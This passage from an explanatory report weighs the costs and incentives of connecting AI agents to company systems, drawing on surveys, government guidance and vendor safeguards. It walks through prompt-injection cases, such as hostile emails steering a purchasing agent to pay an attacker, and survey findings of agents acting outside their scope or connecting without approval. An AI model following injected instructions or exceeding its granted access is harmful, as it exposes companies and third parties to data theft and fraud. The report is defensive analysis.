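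In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope: 29% reported a measurable impact, such as exposed data or financial loss, and 36% caught the problem before it had one. TechInformed gives the two smaller figures as shares of all respondents, which fits because they add up to 65%, though SecureWorld presents them as shares of the 65%. Neither EMA's figures nor Trellix's distinguish prompt injection from an agent's own mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate N × p.

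Despite these incidents, 46% of EMA's respondents were scaling agents across several departments, and another 31% were moving prototypes into production. Only 2.5%, or five organisations, had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Carrying on was sensible if the incidents were minor and the benefits large. But EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so the 2.5% excludes any that had already decided against them.

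A survey of 1,100 decision-makers, reported by Zorz in October 2026, is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies weigh the risk carefully. Zorz's article quotes only an Illumio executive, so Illumio probably sponsored the survey. It found that 70% of respondents now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

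Giving agents more freedom can be reasonable, because the best models became much harder to hijack during 2026 and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. It is more worrying that 62% of the companies surveyed agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. A company taking a risk sensibly would usually estimate the loss before accepting it. Three in four had also had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval.

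The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Defining exactly what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. The other three quarters may still have permission rules but consider two other controls more important. Containment from outside the agent was among the most popular answers, and it can limit an attack even if the written permissions are poor.

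Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio blames friction. Companies find it hard to work out what a new agent should be allowed to do, and they don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but he says "that day rarely comes". In the formula's terms, a company that restricts an agent notices C at once, when the agent stops doing something useful, but may never notice the reduction in expected loss.

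### When other people bear the loss

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, expected problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

His main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks in those three countries became careless, and waves of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

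Anderson also borrows the economist Hal Varian's example of computer users who might spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using those machines against Amazon. The invented company's safeguard has the same problem, since most of the $800,000 reduction in expected loss would benefit other people.

For connected agents, the evidence that companies are careful mainly when they would suffer themselves is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic put tighter limits on payment connectors, which fits this explanation but could have other causes. If the explanation is right, banks and insurers should be slower to connect agents, because regulators and customers can hold them to account. Stacklok's figures fit, since far fewer financial firms than software companies had MCP in broad production. But in Docker's survey, the share using agents was slightly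 higher in financial services (58%) than in the technology industry (54%).

Even a clear difference between industries wouldn't prove that companies are more cautious when they bear more of the losses, since a bank may be cautious because its losses are larger. Cash machines were a better test because similar banks used similar machines under different liability rules. The closest test for agents would compare companies in one industry before and after a court or regulator made them pay for leaks. Until someone does this, the evidence for this explanation comes more from other areas of computer security than from measurements of agents.

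### Who approves an agent and who answers for it

In a company with many departments, no single person weighs both sides of the formula. Suppose the invented company's operations director approves the agent. The director gets credit for the $500,000 and can expect little blame for a leak, because the security chief would be held responsible. For the director, s is close to zero even if the company would have to pay for the entire loss.

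In EMA's survey, chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments, and security chiefs approve 15.8%. In the Trellix survey, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and most worried about their own liability. If both surveys are roughly right, security chiefs are increasingly accountable for agents that someone else approved.

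The division is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. About 68% of EMA's respondents said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment, so security staff can often hold up an agent even when someone else gives final approval. Technology chiefs also face consequences when systems fail, and their departments usually aren't the ones that gain from an agent. The division would be clearest where a finance or sales manager both wants the agent and can approve it, but EMA's figures don't isolate those cases.

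EMA could test this explanation more directly with the answers it already has. About 110 of its respondents work where a technology or information chief approves agents, and about 32 work where the security chief does. If it matters who approves agents, a larger share of the 32 should give agents only the access they need. The sample of 32 is small, and cautious companies may be more likely to give security chiefs this power, but the comparison would still be better than comparing who approves agents in one survey with who worries about them in another.

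Some companies haven't decided who is responsible. Splunk, a maker of monitoring software owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Of these, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). Splunk's Mark Woods said that when monitoring agents is everyone's job, "it becomes nobody's job". Monitoring here includes looking for factual errors as well as attacks, so the figures show general confusion rather than a decision to leave security chiefs with the risk.

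Managers may also connect agents because doing what other companies do protects them from blame. Anderson noted that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because they are then less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. Connecting a famous vendor's agent, as competitors have done, gives a manager a similar defence after a leak. Refusing and falling behind would be harder to justify, because the manager couldn't show that the refusal had prevented an attack.

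### Companies that hold back

Surveys can also make companies look cautious. Apono, which sells access-management software, had a research firm survey 250 senior security professionals in December 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). Security and data concerns had slowed, narrowed or added review steps to agent projects at 98% of organisations, according to the headline result in CIO Influence's *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI*.

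An extra review step is far from a refusal, though. Of Apono's respondents, 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21% reported significant delays or a reduced scope. All of them also agreed that attacks on agents would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Security professionals seldom agree unanimously, so the wording of the questions may have encouraged dramatic answers. The 21% figure is more useful than the unanimous one, and the companies it covers were still going ahead in some form.

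Docker's respondents most often named security as the barrier to scaling agents (40%), ahead of cost, complexity, a lack of skilled staff and unclear value. Security and governance also came first, at 43%, in Rubrik's *Guide to AI Agent Security*, which draws on responses from 200 executives. But 60% of the organisations in Docker's survey already had agents in production, a third of them at an early stage. A company with security concerns can limit an agent to one department, or keep it away from the payment system, and still use it.

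Stripe and Block refuse particular connections but use agents heavily elsewhere. Companies that block agents or AI browsers altogether are harder to count, because surveys such as EMA's exclude them and a company has little reason to announce that it didn't install a product.

Security teams are cautious about using agents in their own work. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports findings from Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company. A quarter of security teams were using agents for cyber defence, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans. Their worries included data leaks, poor audit records and agents that confidently make wrong decisions.

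Most security teams that use AI keep a person involved. Darktrace found that 70% of security professionals let AI act in their operations centre only with human approval, and 14% let it take some actions independently. Among executives, 18% believed that AI could take some actions independently, so they may slightly overestimate how much their staff trust it.

These figures show what people choose when they would have to clean up after their own mistakes, but not whether security teams block other departments' agents. The split inside the firm may not be the only reason for security teams' caution, since they also know more about attacks, and a wrong move in an operations centre can shut down a whole company. Still, a manager in another department who hears that the security team tightly restricts its own agents should probably ask why.

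### What six government agencies advise

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance that is much stricter than common practice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest considering alternatives first, including dropping processes that have little value.

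One of the agencies' examples closely resembles the purchasing assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the organisation is slow to notice.

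EMA's survey shows how far companies are from following specific parts of this advice:

| What the agencies recommend | What EMA's respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Give an agent only the privileges its task requires | 33% do this |
| Check authorisation at the time of each request | 34% check when the agent acts |
| Keep a trusted registry of agents | 47% can't reliably list their agents |
| Give each agent its own identity | 54.5% require this and enforce it |
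| Limit tools to a regularly verified allow-list | 14% let agents make any MCP connection, and 49% of those with a list have a team that regularly maintains it |
| Keep comprehensive logs | 46% can't easily produce a full record of an agent's past 30 days |

Cequence benefits from low scores here, but respondents had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. Most of these controls are also standard for human accounts. A company that gives each employee a separate login and removes it when they leave already knows how to do something similar for an agent.

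### Is the advice too strict to follow?

A company could fairly argue that the guidance rules out most of what makes agents useful. A purchasing mailbox contains personal data, and a contract folder is sensitive by almost any definition. Even the read-only version of the purchasing assistant, which can't pay or browse, would probably violate the guidance.

The agencies don't seem to expect everyone to follow their advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks. They begin by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, controls that would seldom be needed if agents did only low-risk tasks. The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, around 60 of them in sections aimed partly at organisations that run agents.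 A manufacturer with three IT staff could not follow them all, and the agencies don't rank them by how much protection each provides.

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes the general case for ignoring security advice of this kind. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. Advice that prevented every such attack would still waste time overall if following it took each user more than about one second a day. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, concluded that people who rejected advice on passwords and suspicious web addresses were behaving rationally.

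The invented company can make much the same argument. By refusing to connect, it would give up $500,000 a year to avoid $300,000 of its own expected losses. But Herley also compares the cost of advice with the total direct losses, whoever bears them. The total expected loss here is $1 million, so by that standard the company should follow the guidance. If the chance of success per email were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the total would fall to $400,000 and following the guidance would cost more than it saved. Herley could use data on online fraud to argue that the losses were small. Nobody has comparable figures for hijacked agents, so the agencies and any company that calls the guidance excessive are both partly guessing.

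The agencies also have their own reasons to be cautious because, like a company's security chief, they take criticism after a breach and get little credit for the hours that agents save. They conclude by asking organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Those priorities are reasonable for a power grid but questionable for an agent that schedules meetings.

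Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the guidance as aimed at high-impact government and infrastructure systems, though Forrester expects other organisations to adopt it too. The agencies address industry as well as government. They advise caution until security practices and standards mature, and they recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access in stages. A company could expand access in stages without accepting the strict limit, by connecting the file store first and the payment system only after months of complete logs with no sign of problems.

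### Agents that staff connect without permission

A ban may not keep agents out of a company. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns security chiefs that employees may adopt OpenClaw, the agent installed in the Cline attack, with or without approval. Okta, which sells identity-management software, surveyed executives and knowledge workers for *AI Agents at Work 2026* and found unclear policies and widespread use of unapproved AI tools. But every knowledge worker surveyed had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the survey probably overstates how common unapproved use is among all office staff.

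Employees have a strong personal incentive to connect an agent. One that clears the inbox might save them an hour a day, while their employer would bear nearly all the loss from a leak. The company may not even know there is an agent to monitor. It can also lose track of agents it set up itself. SecureWorld reports that many abandoned pilots had real credentials that nobody cleaned up.

Banning agents prevents less loss if staff use them without approval. Suppose the invented company bans agents, but staff connect their own, which cause $100,000 a year in expected losses. An approved agent with expected losses of $300,000 a year would add only $200,000 if it replaced all of them, so a smaller benefit would justify connecting it. This argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to connect an agent, and it fails if staff keep using their own agents after the company approves one.

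The argument also doesn't justify giving the approved agent every connector. Most employees who install their own agent probably want help with reading and sorting, and a company can offer that without connecting the agent to a browser or a payment tool.

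## How vendors weigh breadth of connection against risk

Vendors make part of the decision for their customers, because a company that never changes its agent's settings gets the vendor's defaults. The large vendors have mostly kept connections available, trained their models to resist prompt injection, and made the tightest restrictions optional. Customers keep the functions they pay for, but those who need a restriction have to know that it exists.

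### What a vendor can do, and who pays

A vendor with a new mailbox connector has roughly six choices, and it can combine several of them:

| Vendor's choice | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Hold the connector back | Customers who wanted it, and the vendor if a rival offers it |
| Release it switched off | Administrators, who have to decide about it, and users who never hear of it |
| Warn about it | Users, who read the warning and still carry the risk |
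| Restrict what the agent can do | Users who lose functions |
| Check content and actions as the agent works | The vendor for building the checks, and the customer for some of the computing |
| Train the model to resist attacks | Mostly the vendor |

A warning costs the vendor almost nothing. Checks have a running cost, which customers may notice. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that automatic checking uses more of a customer's usage limit than the other modes. Training the model is expensive, but the vendor pays for it once per model, and every customer benefits without losing a function.

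When an agent is hijacked, standard contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. A vendor that considered only its own costs would therefore issue warnings freely and invest in training, but be reluctant to restrict what its agents can do. OpenAI's choices fit this pattern fairly well, though it has also built one of the strictest settings on the market.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced the setting in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules in the software block certain functions whatever the model decides. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the effects:

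| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear, though users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though uploaded files still work |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |
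| Apps in workspaces that an administrator manages | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to its network access |

Lockdown Mode is an egress control that a customer can switch on without building anything. It targets the last part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, connected it to the trifecta and wrote that it "looks really good to me". OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text in an uploaded invoice can still distort ChatGPT's answer. The guarantee also depends on the mode covering every route by which data can leave. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had found a bypass, which OpenAI then patched.

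The protection is weaker in a managed workspace, where administrators choose which apps to leave on. OpenAI advises them to consider whether an attacker could see the result of an action. By that test, an agent could read the purchasing firm's contracts with some caution but shouldn't reply to suppliers, because the recipient might be the attacker.

OpenAI has broadened its description of who needs Lockdown Mode. In February it said the mode was for a "small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users didn't need it. Its help page now says the mode is for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, which could include almost any purchasing department. OpenAI also used to say in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as The Decoder reported. It has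 since removed that reassurance and now calls prompt injection a known security risk. But Lockdown Mode is still off by default, and users with personal or small-business accounts who turn it on can turn it off again for a single chat.

OpenAI has a good reason not to make this version the default, because it removes agent mode and live browsing, which many customers bought ChatGPT partly to use. A milder default could let ChatGPT browse freely until it opened a private file, then limit it to stored pages for the rest of the conversation. This would follow Meta's Rule of Two and would not affect chats that never combine private files with live browsing. It would still break the purchasing assistant's delivery check unless that ran in a separate session.

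### Elevated Risk labels and the case for informed choice

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on a few features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. A developer giving Codex internet access, for example, sees the label on the settings screen with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can limit Codex to listed websites and certain kinds of request. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

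OpenAI's stated reason is that some users may be comfortable with these risks and that users should be able to decide for themselves, though they do so without its standard warranties.

OpenAI can reasonably let customers decide how much access to give an agent. A developer who lets an agent look up documentation for a public project has little to lose, while a law firm that does the same in a folder of client files has a lot. OpenAI can't easily tell the two apart, and a ban that protected the firm would also block the developer. Administrators can also set a plugin to be installed for everyone, available on request or disabled, and a separate permission controls when ChatGPT asks before using an app.

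But the label doesn't give developers enough information for an informed choice, because it states that an attack is possible without stating how likely one is to work. The person who connects the agent may also not be the one who bears the loss. For example, an employee could connect a mailbox containing the bank details of a sole trader, who would be harmed by a leak without ever having seen the label.

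An optional setting also does nothing for people who don't switch it on. OpenAI's help page gives no usage figures for Lockdown Mode. The closest comparison is from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which reported in March that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server. That mode would have stopped the agent in the 2025 GitHub demonstration from publishing private data in a pull request. Many of the other 83% presumably want their agent to open pull requests.

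Low use would matter less if the people most at risk switched the setting on. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent. Attackers target 50 of them, who each have a 10% chance of a theft in a year, while the other 950 each have a 0.1% chance. The expected number of thefts is 5.95, of which the 50 targets account for 5. If the setting blocked every theft and only those 50 people used it, it would prevent 84% of the expected thefts, compared with 5% if 50 people chosen at random used it.

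OpenAI's original advice makes sense if attackers pick their victims and the victims know they are targets. Executives at prominent companies probably know this, but a clerk who reads supplier invoices probably doesn't. Criminals who send the same email to thousands of inboxes don't pick victims, so protection against mass mailings depends almost entirely on the default.

### Anthropic's browser agent, released in stages

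Anthropic limited access to its browser agent at first and widened it as test results improved. Claude for Chrome began as a limited pilot in 2025. That November, Anthropic opened a beta to everyone on its Max plan, and in August 2026 it made the extension generally available on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the pilot gave the company time to strengthen its defences against prompt injection, and those defences made it confident enough for a general release.

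The November 2025 step shows how much a staged release depends on the test behind it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported that the company's own automated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time, and called that a meaningful risk. On a harder test that Anthropic later built from professional attackers' work, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the model released that November, even with the strongest safeguards then available. Anthropic was open about both numbers, and perhaps nobody had thought of the newer attacks in 2025. Still, the product was much easier to hijack than the release test suggested, and the same could be true of products with near-zero attack success rates today.

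Anthropic has since relaxed some restrictions and tightened others. During the pilot, according to Tech2Geek, the extension blocked financial sites by default and asked for confirmation before a purchase. Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, and Anthropic bars it from making purchases in any mode. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". No simple rule can enforce this prohibition, because prompt injection makes it hard to tell whether Claude is following the user or an email.

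The most important change is that the side panel now runs in "Automatically approve" mode by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. A classifier checks each action, and Claude stops for the user only when an action looks unsafe or belongs to a protected category, such as downloading a file. Users can switch back to manual approval. People often approve dangerous commands without noticing, so the new default may well be safer as well as faster.

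Anthropic sets stricter defaults for organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The extension is off at first, and even after the customer turns it on, it can't open any site until the customer allows specific sites or changes the policy. As with payment connectors, vendors are most careful with data that outside rules protect. Other companies can also set up an allow-list, but they have to do so on their own initiative.

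Anthropic's sales pitch for its Claude browser extension fits poorly with its safety advice. The release announcement recommends the extension for internal dashboards, older systems and vendor portals, using the employee's existing logins. The safety page strongly advises against using it on work accounts with sensitive company data, on contracts, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. A firm that followed this advice literally could hardly use the product for purchasing. Customers will probably follow the announcement and bear the responsibility, since the safety page makes them answerable for everything Claude does in the browser.

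### Google's limits on where an agent can go

Google built more of its protection into the structure of the browser. Its Chrome security team combines fixed rules with model-based checks, aiming to make attacks difficult and costly. One model plans the agent's actions, and a separate critic checks whether each action serves the user's goal. According to 9to5Google, the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures, control returns to the user.

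Chrome also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to its task. For the purchasing assistant, this could allow the carrier's tracking page while blocking an attacker's site set up to receive stolen prices. The firm wouldn't have to maintain a list of allowed sites, which is one of the main burdens of egress control, but it would have to rely on Google's software to determine which sites are relevant. The critic would probably be less effective against a false payment, because paying an invoice serves the employee's goal and a description of the action may not show that the account number is wrong.

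Google set different defaults for reading pages and for acting on them. When Google (2025) brought the Gemini assistant in Chrome to companies that use Workspace, it turned the assistant on by default unless an administrator had already disabled the Gemini app. Auto browse, the feature that clicks and types, came later and with more restrictions. Google Cloud says administrators can turn it on by policy for eligible Workspace users, and that it pauses before making a purchase or sending an email. Administrators can also set lists of allowed and blocked sites. In May 2026, Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page still listed auto browse as unavailable to users whose browser an employer manages, so Google seems to have been cautious about offering it to businesses.

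Microsoft puts more emphasis on central administration. Tina Schuchman, who leads engineering for Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building agents, said in a statement published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project that MCP let the platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Foundry connects the tools through a single point and manages governance, identity and monitoring centrally. This makes thousands of tools much easier for an administrator to control than handling each one separately, but it also makes it easier to connect that many.

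### What MCP leaves to others

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its designers' choices affect all four companies' agents. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorisation optional. Developers who support it over the web should follow the standard scheme, but a server that accepts calls from anyone still complies with the specification.

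Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) cites a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found 7,973 live remote MCP servers and could reach tools on 40.55% of them without authentication. Some of the open servers probably offer only public information, such as weather forecasts, and need no login. Waxell sells controls for agents, so it has an interest in the figure.

In May 2026, America's National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which argues that the protocol's spread has "outpaced the development of its security model", much as happened with early web protocols. The agency quotes a statement in MCP's own documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". It also describes how a harmless server can become dangerous without anyone intending it. For example, a developer sets up a weather server without restrictions, and someone later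 reuses it to look up people or property at the same location.

The NSA advises organisations that use MCP to choose maintained servers, run them locally for private data, send outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, isolate each tool and log every call. It also recommends scanning the company network for MCP servers that nobody approved, but it doesn't tell organisations to avoid MCP. The customer has to carry out all of these measures. A large bank can do that, but a small manufacturer would probably rely on its vendor's settings.

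### The July 2026 revision

MCP's maintainers released a new specification two months later, and it addresses several of the NSA's concerns. The main purpose of the release was to make servers easier to run at scale, so some of the security gains are side effects. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) covers the details:

| The NSA's concern in May | After the July revision |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | Still optional |
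| Servers can send requests to the client | A server can only ask for more input in its reply, and the client then decides whether to retry |
| An attacker can hijack a session | The protocol no longer has sessions, though a server can create its own identifiers |
| Rules for handling access tokens are loose | Clients must tie login credentials to the service that issued them and must not use them elsewhere |
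| A trusted server can change what it does without fresh approval | No new approval step |
| Logging is left to developers | A shared convention for tracing requests, while MCP's own logging feature is being retired |

The revision also fixes a login weakness. When an agent uses several login services, an attacker may be able to trick it into sending one service's login code to another. Services should now include their identity in the reply, and if they do, the agent's software must check it before using the code. The Agentic AI Foundation counts six refinements of this kind and notes that none is fundamentally new, since ordinary web logins have used them for years. That long use makes them dependable, but it also suggests that MCP could have adopted them earlier.

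Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway, software that all of a company's agent traffic passes through, can read the header and block the call without opening the message. This should help companies where, according to the foundation, developers connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone in charge of the platform could question it.

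Akamai, which sells web security, was more critical, arguing that the revision moves security decisions from the protocol to the people who write and run servers, according to SecurityWeek. For example, to keep session information between calls, a server now creates an identifier and has the model pass it back as an ordinary argument. If the server doesn't check that the identifier belongs to the caller, one customer might reach another's data. The identifier also sits in the model's context, so an attacker could use hostile text to try to get the model to reveal or replace it.

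### Logging in once for every connector

A month before the revision, the Model Context Protocol project declared its enterprise authorisation extension stable. It works through the identity provider, the service that already handles a company's employee logins:

1. An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers.
2. An employee signs in to the agent with the usual company login.
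3. The agent's software gets a signed statement of the employee's identity from the identity provider.
4. It exchanges this statement for an access token at each permitted server, without showing the employee a consent screen.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, as do servers from companies such as Atlassian, Figma and Linear. The extension lets a company see and revoke access in one place, and it prevents employees from accidentally connecting a personal account to a work tool.

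The project also supports the extension because, when employees have to authorise each server separately, the effort "keeps most of them switched off". But a connector that is switched off can't help an attacker. If an administrator approves ten servers for the purchasing department, every agent there may now have all ten from the first login, whether or not anyone needs them. The extension gives the company better control over each connection, but by default it also increases the number of connections. Rebholz, in *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, advises every company to turn the feature on, but he also writes that it fixes the problem "just enough to make you think you've solved it".

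Neither the extension nor the revision stops prompt injection. Suppose the purchasing firm has both. The employee signs in and asks the assistant to pay the matching invoices, and the mail server returns the hostile email. The model then writes a payment call with the attacker's account number. The gateway reads the header, confirms that the employee may use the payment tool, and allows the call. Every identity check passes correctly because the employee and the assistant are who they claim to be.

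One minor change to the protocol could help a firm check where its payments go. A server can now mark chosen arguments for the agent's software to copy into headers as well, and these could include the account number in a payment call. The gateway could then compare that number with the supplier register and block an unknown account. The change makes this check easier to build, but the firm still has to write the rule.

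### Why MCP's maintainers keep it flexible

MCP's maintainers have considered the trifecta, and they have better reasons for not building in more protection than the NSA's summary suggests. A server can already attach hints to each tool, such as whether the tool only reads data or could destroy something. The maintainers made these hints optional because they wanted to make it easy for people to start writing servers. Under the specification, a missing hint defaults to the worst case, but agents vary in how strictly they apply that default.

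Requiring hints wouldn't be much safer, because a hostile server can send a false one. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an agent's software could use a hint it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by treating every hint as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. In practice, most agent software treats any server the user installed as trusted.

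The danger also depends on which tools are combined. A tool's developer can't know what else the user will connect, so a label on one tool isn't enough to judge the risk.

According to the project, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmation boxes as friction and prefer to isolate the agent, while large companies want many more labels than exist today. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services said MCP is valuable to companies because it clearly identifies an agent's traffic, which gives them a place to apply their own rules.

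These arguments are convincing for prompt injection, because a protocol that carries messages can't distinguish a legitimate invoice from a malicious one, but they are weaker for authentication. The maintainers could require a login for any remote server that handles private data, and still exempt servers that provide weather forecasts and programs that run on the user's own computer. That would exclude some careless developers and perhaps slow the project's growth.

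The most promising idea would use labels to track a whole session. If a label marked a tool as returning outsiders' text, the agent's software could treat the session as tainted after the tool's first use and require approval before anything leaves the company. In March the Model Context Protocol project had five open proposals for new labels or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity that staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. But the project's August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) doesn't mention prompt injection. Its five priorities include agent identity and enterprise security. Proposals outside the priorities have to wait for scarce reviewing time, so progress on this kind of label may be slow.

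### Does competition reward safety?

Vendors compete on robustness. Anthropic opened its November 2025 announcement by claiming that Claude Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard in robustness to prompt injections", and a company wouldn't lead with that unless it expected customers to care. OpenAI publishes its own robustness figures. Anthropic and Google have also held back browser agents that they could have sold to more people sooner, which suggests they feared the consequences of a bad incident.

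There is little evidence that resistance to prompt injection wins or loses customers. Nobody has shown that a vendor lost a major contract over prompt injection, even after EchoLeak, or that a buyer chose an agent because it was harder to hijack. By contrast, the growth of MCP shows that customers favor agents that connect to more services. Downloads of its developer kits quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026, during which the NSA issued its warning.

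Companies' statements for the July release offer limited evidence of what they like to advertise. Of the 17 people quoted, 13 mentioned scale, four used a word such as "secure" or "safer", and none mentioned prompt injection. This doesn't show that the companies ignore security, because the release was mainly about scale, although it also tightened authorisation.

Buyers can easily count an agent's connectors, but they can't easily compare its robustness with that of other agents, because published attack success rates come from different attackers and tests. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using used cars as his example. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have less reason to offer it. Independent comparisons such as PromptArmor's leaderboard could help, provided that buyers read them and vendors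 don't train their models specifically for the tests.

Making an agent more robust has a commercial advantage over restricting it because the product keeps all its functions. No vendor publishes how much it spends on each approach, but vendors' choices suggest that they prefer robustness. OpenAI's strictest restriction is optional. Google's site limits apply automatically, but Google designed them not to interfere with the agent's task. Anthropic used its improved defences to justify letting Claude act without asking.

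This last choice could cancel some or all of the safety gain. In the earlier example, a company's agent received 20 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, so the company could expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. Suppose a better model cuts the chance to 0.1%, and the company responds by connecting more mailboxes and letting the agent work unattended. If the agent then reads 200 hostile emails a year, the company can expect 0.2 successful attacks, twice as many as before. The company may still benefit overall, because the agent is also doing much more work.
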